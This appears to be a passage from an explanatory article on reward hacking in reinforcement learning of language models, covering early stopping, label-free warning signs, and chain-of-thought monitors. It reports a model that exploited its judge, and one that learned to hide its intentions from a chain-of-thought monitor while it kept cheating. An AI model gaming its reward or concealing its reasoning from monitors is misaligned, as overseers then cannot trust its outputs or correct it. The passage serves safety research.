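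Other methods keep the policy close to the answers the reward model learned from, rather than to the policy's own earlier behaviour. This targets the problem more directly, since a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers. It doesn't help if the familiar answers were labelled wrongly.

### Stopping early and keeping a check in reserve

When a policy improves before it starts to exploit the judge, the simplest remedy is to stop training when its performance peaks. But Kenton and colleagues could find their baseline's peak only with the answer key. Kirchner and colleagues also used rules that rely on the key to end their rounds, and they write that they know of no principled way to decide when to stop for legibility.

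A developer could pay experts to label a small set of answers and use those labels only to decide when to stop training. Detecting a gradual decline would require a larger set. For a drop in accuracy from 75% to 73% to equal two standard errors, each of two independent samples would need about 3,800 problems. Reusing the same problems at every check would reduce that number, and a much smaller sample would be enough to detect a collapse like the ones Wang observed. But even a few hundred labels are expensive when each answer takes an expert a day to check.

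Some warning signs of reward hacking can be detected without labels. Wang and colleagues describe a sharp drop in activity in the policy's final layer when the model starts ignoring the prompt and falls back on a template that scores well. Another sign is a cluster of answers with unusual internal representations in the reward model. Researchers have linked both signs to reward hacking in experiments where they could measure it independently, but a fluent answer that addresses the prompt and contains one false step might trigger neither.

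Any warning sign loses some of its value once it is used in training. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers penalized a model for what a monitor saw in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

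Keeping a monitor out of the reward preserves it as a one-off test, because training doesn't push the policy to beat it, but a developer still has to act on what it finds. Discarding every flagged run and retrying until one passes is best-of-N selection against the monitor. This pressure is far weaker than in reinforcement learning, since the developer selects among perhaps ten runs rather than ten million answers. It still favours runs whose faults the monitor misses, so diagnosing and fixing the cause of a warning is safer than restarting the run.
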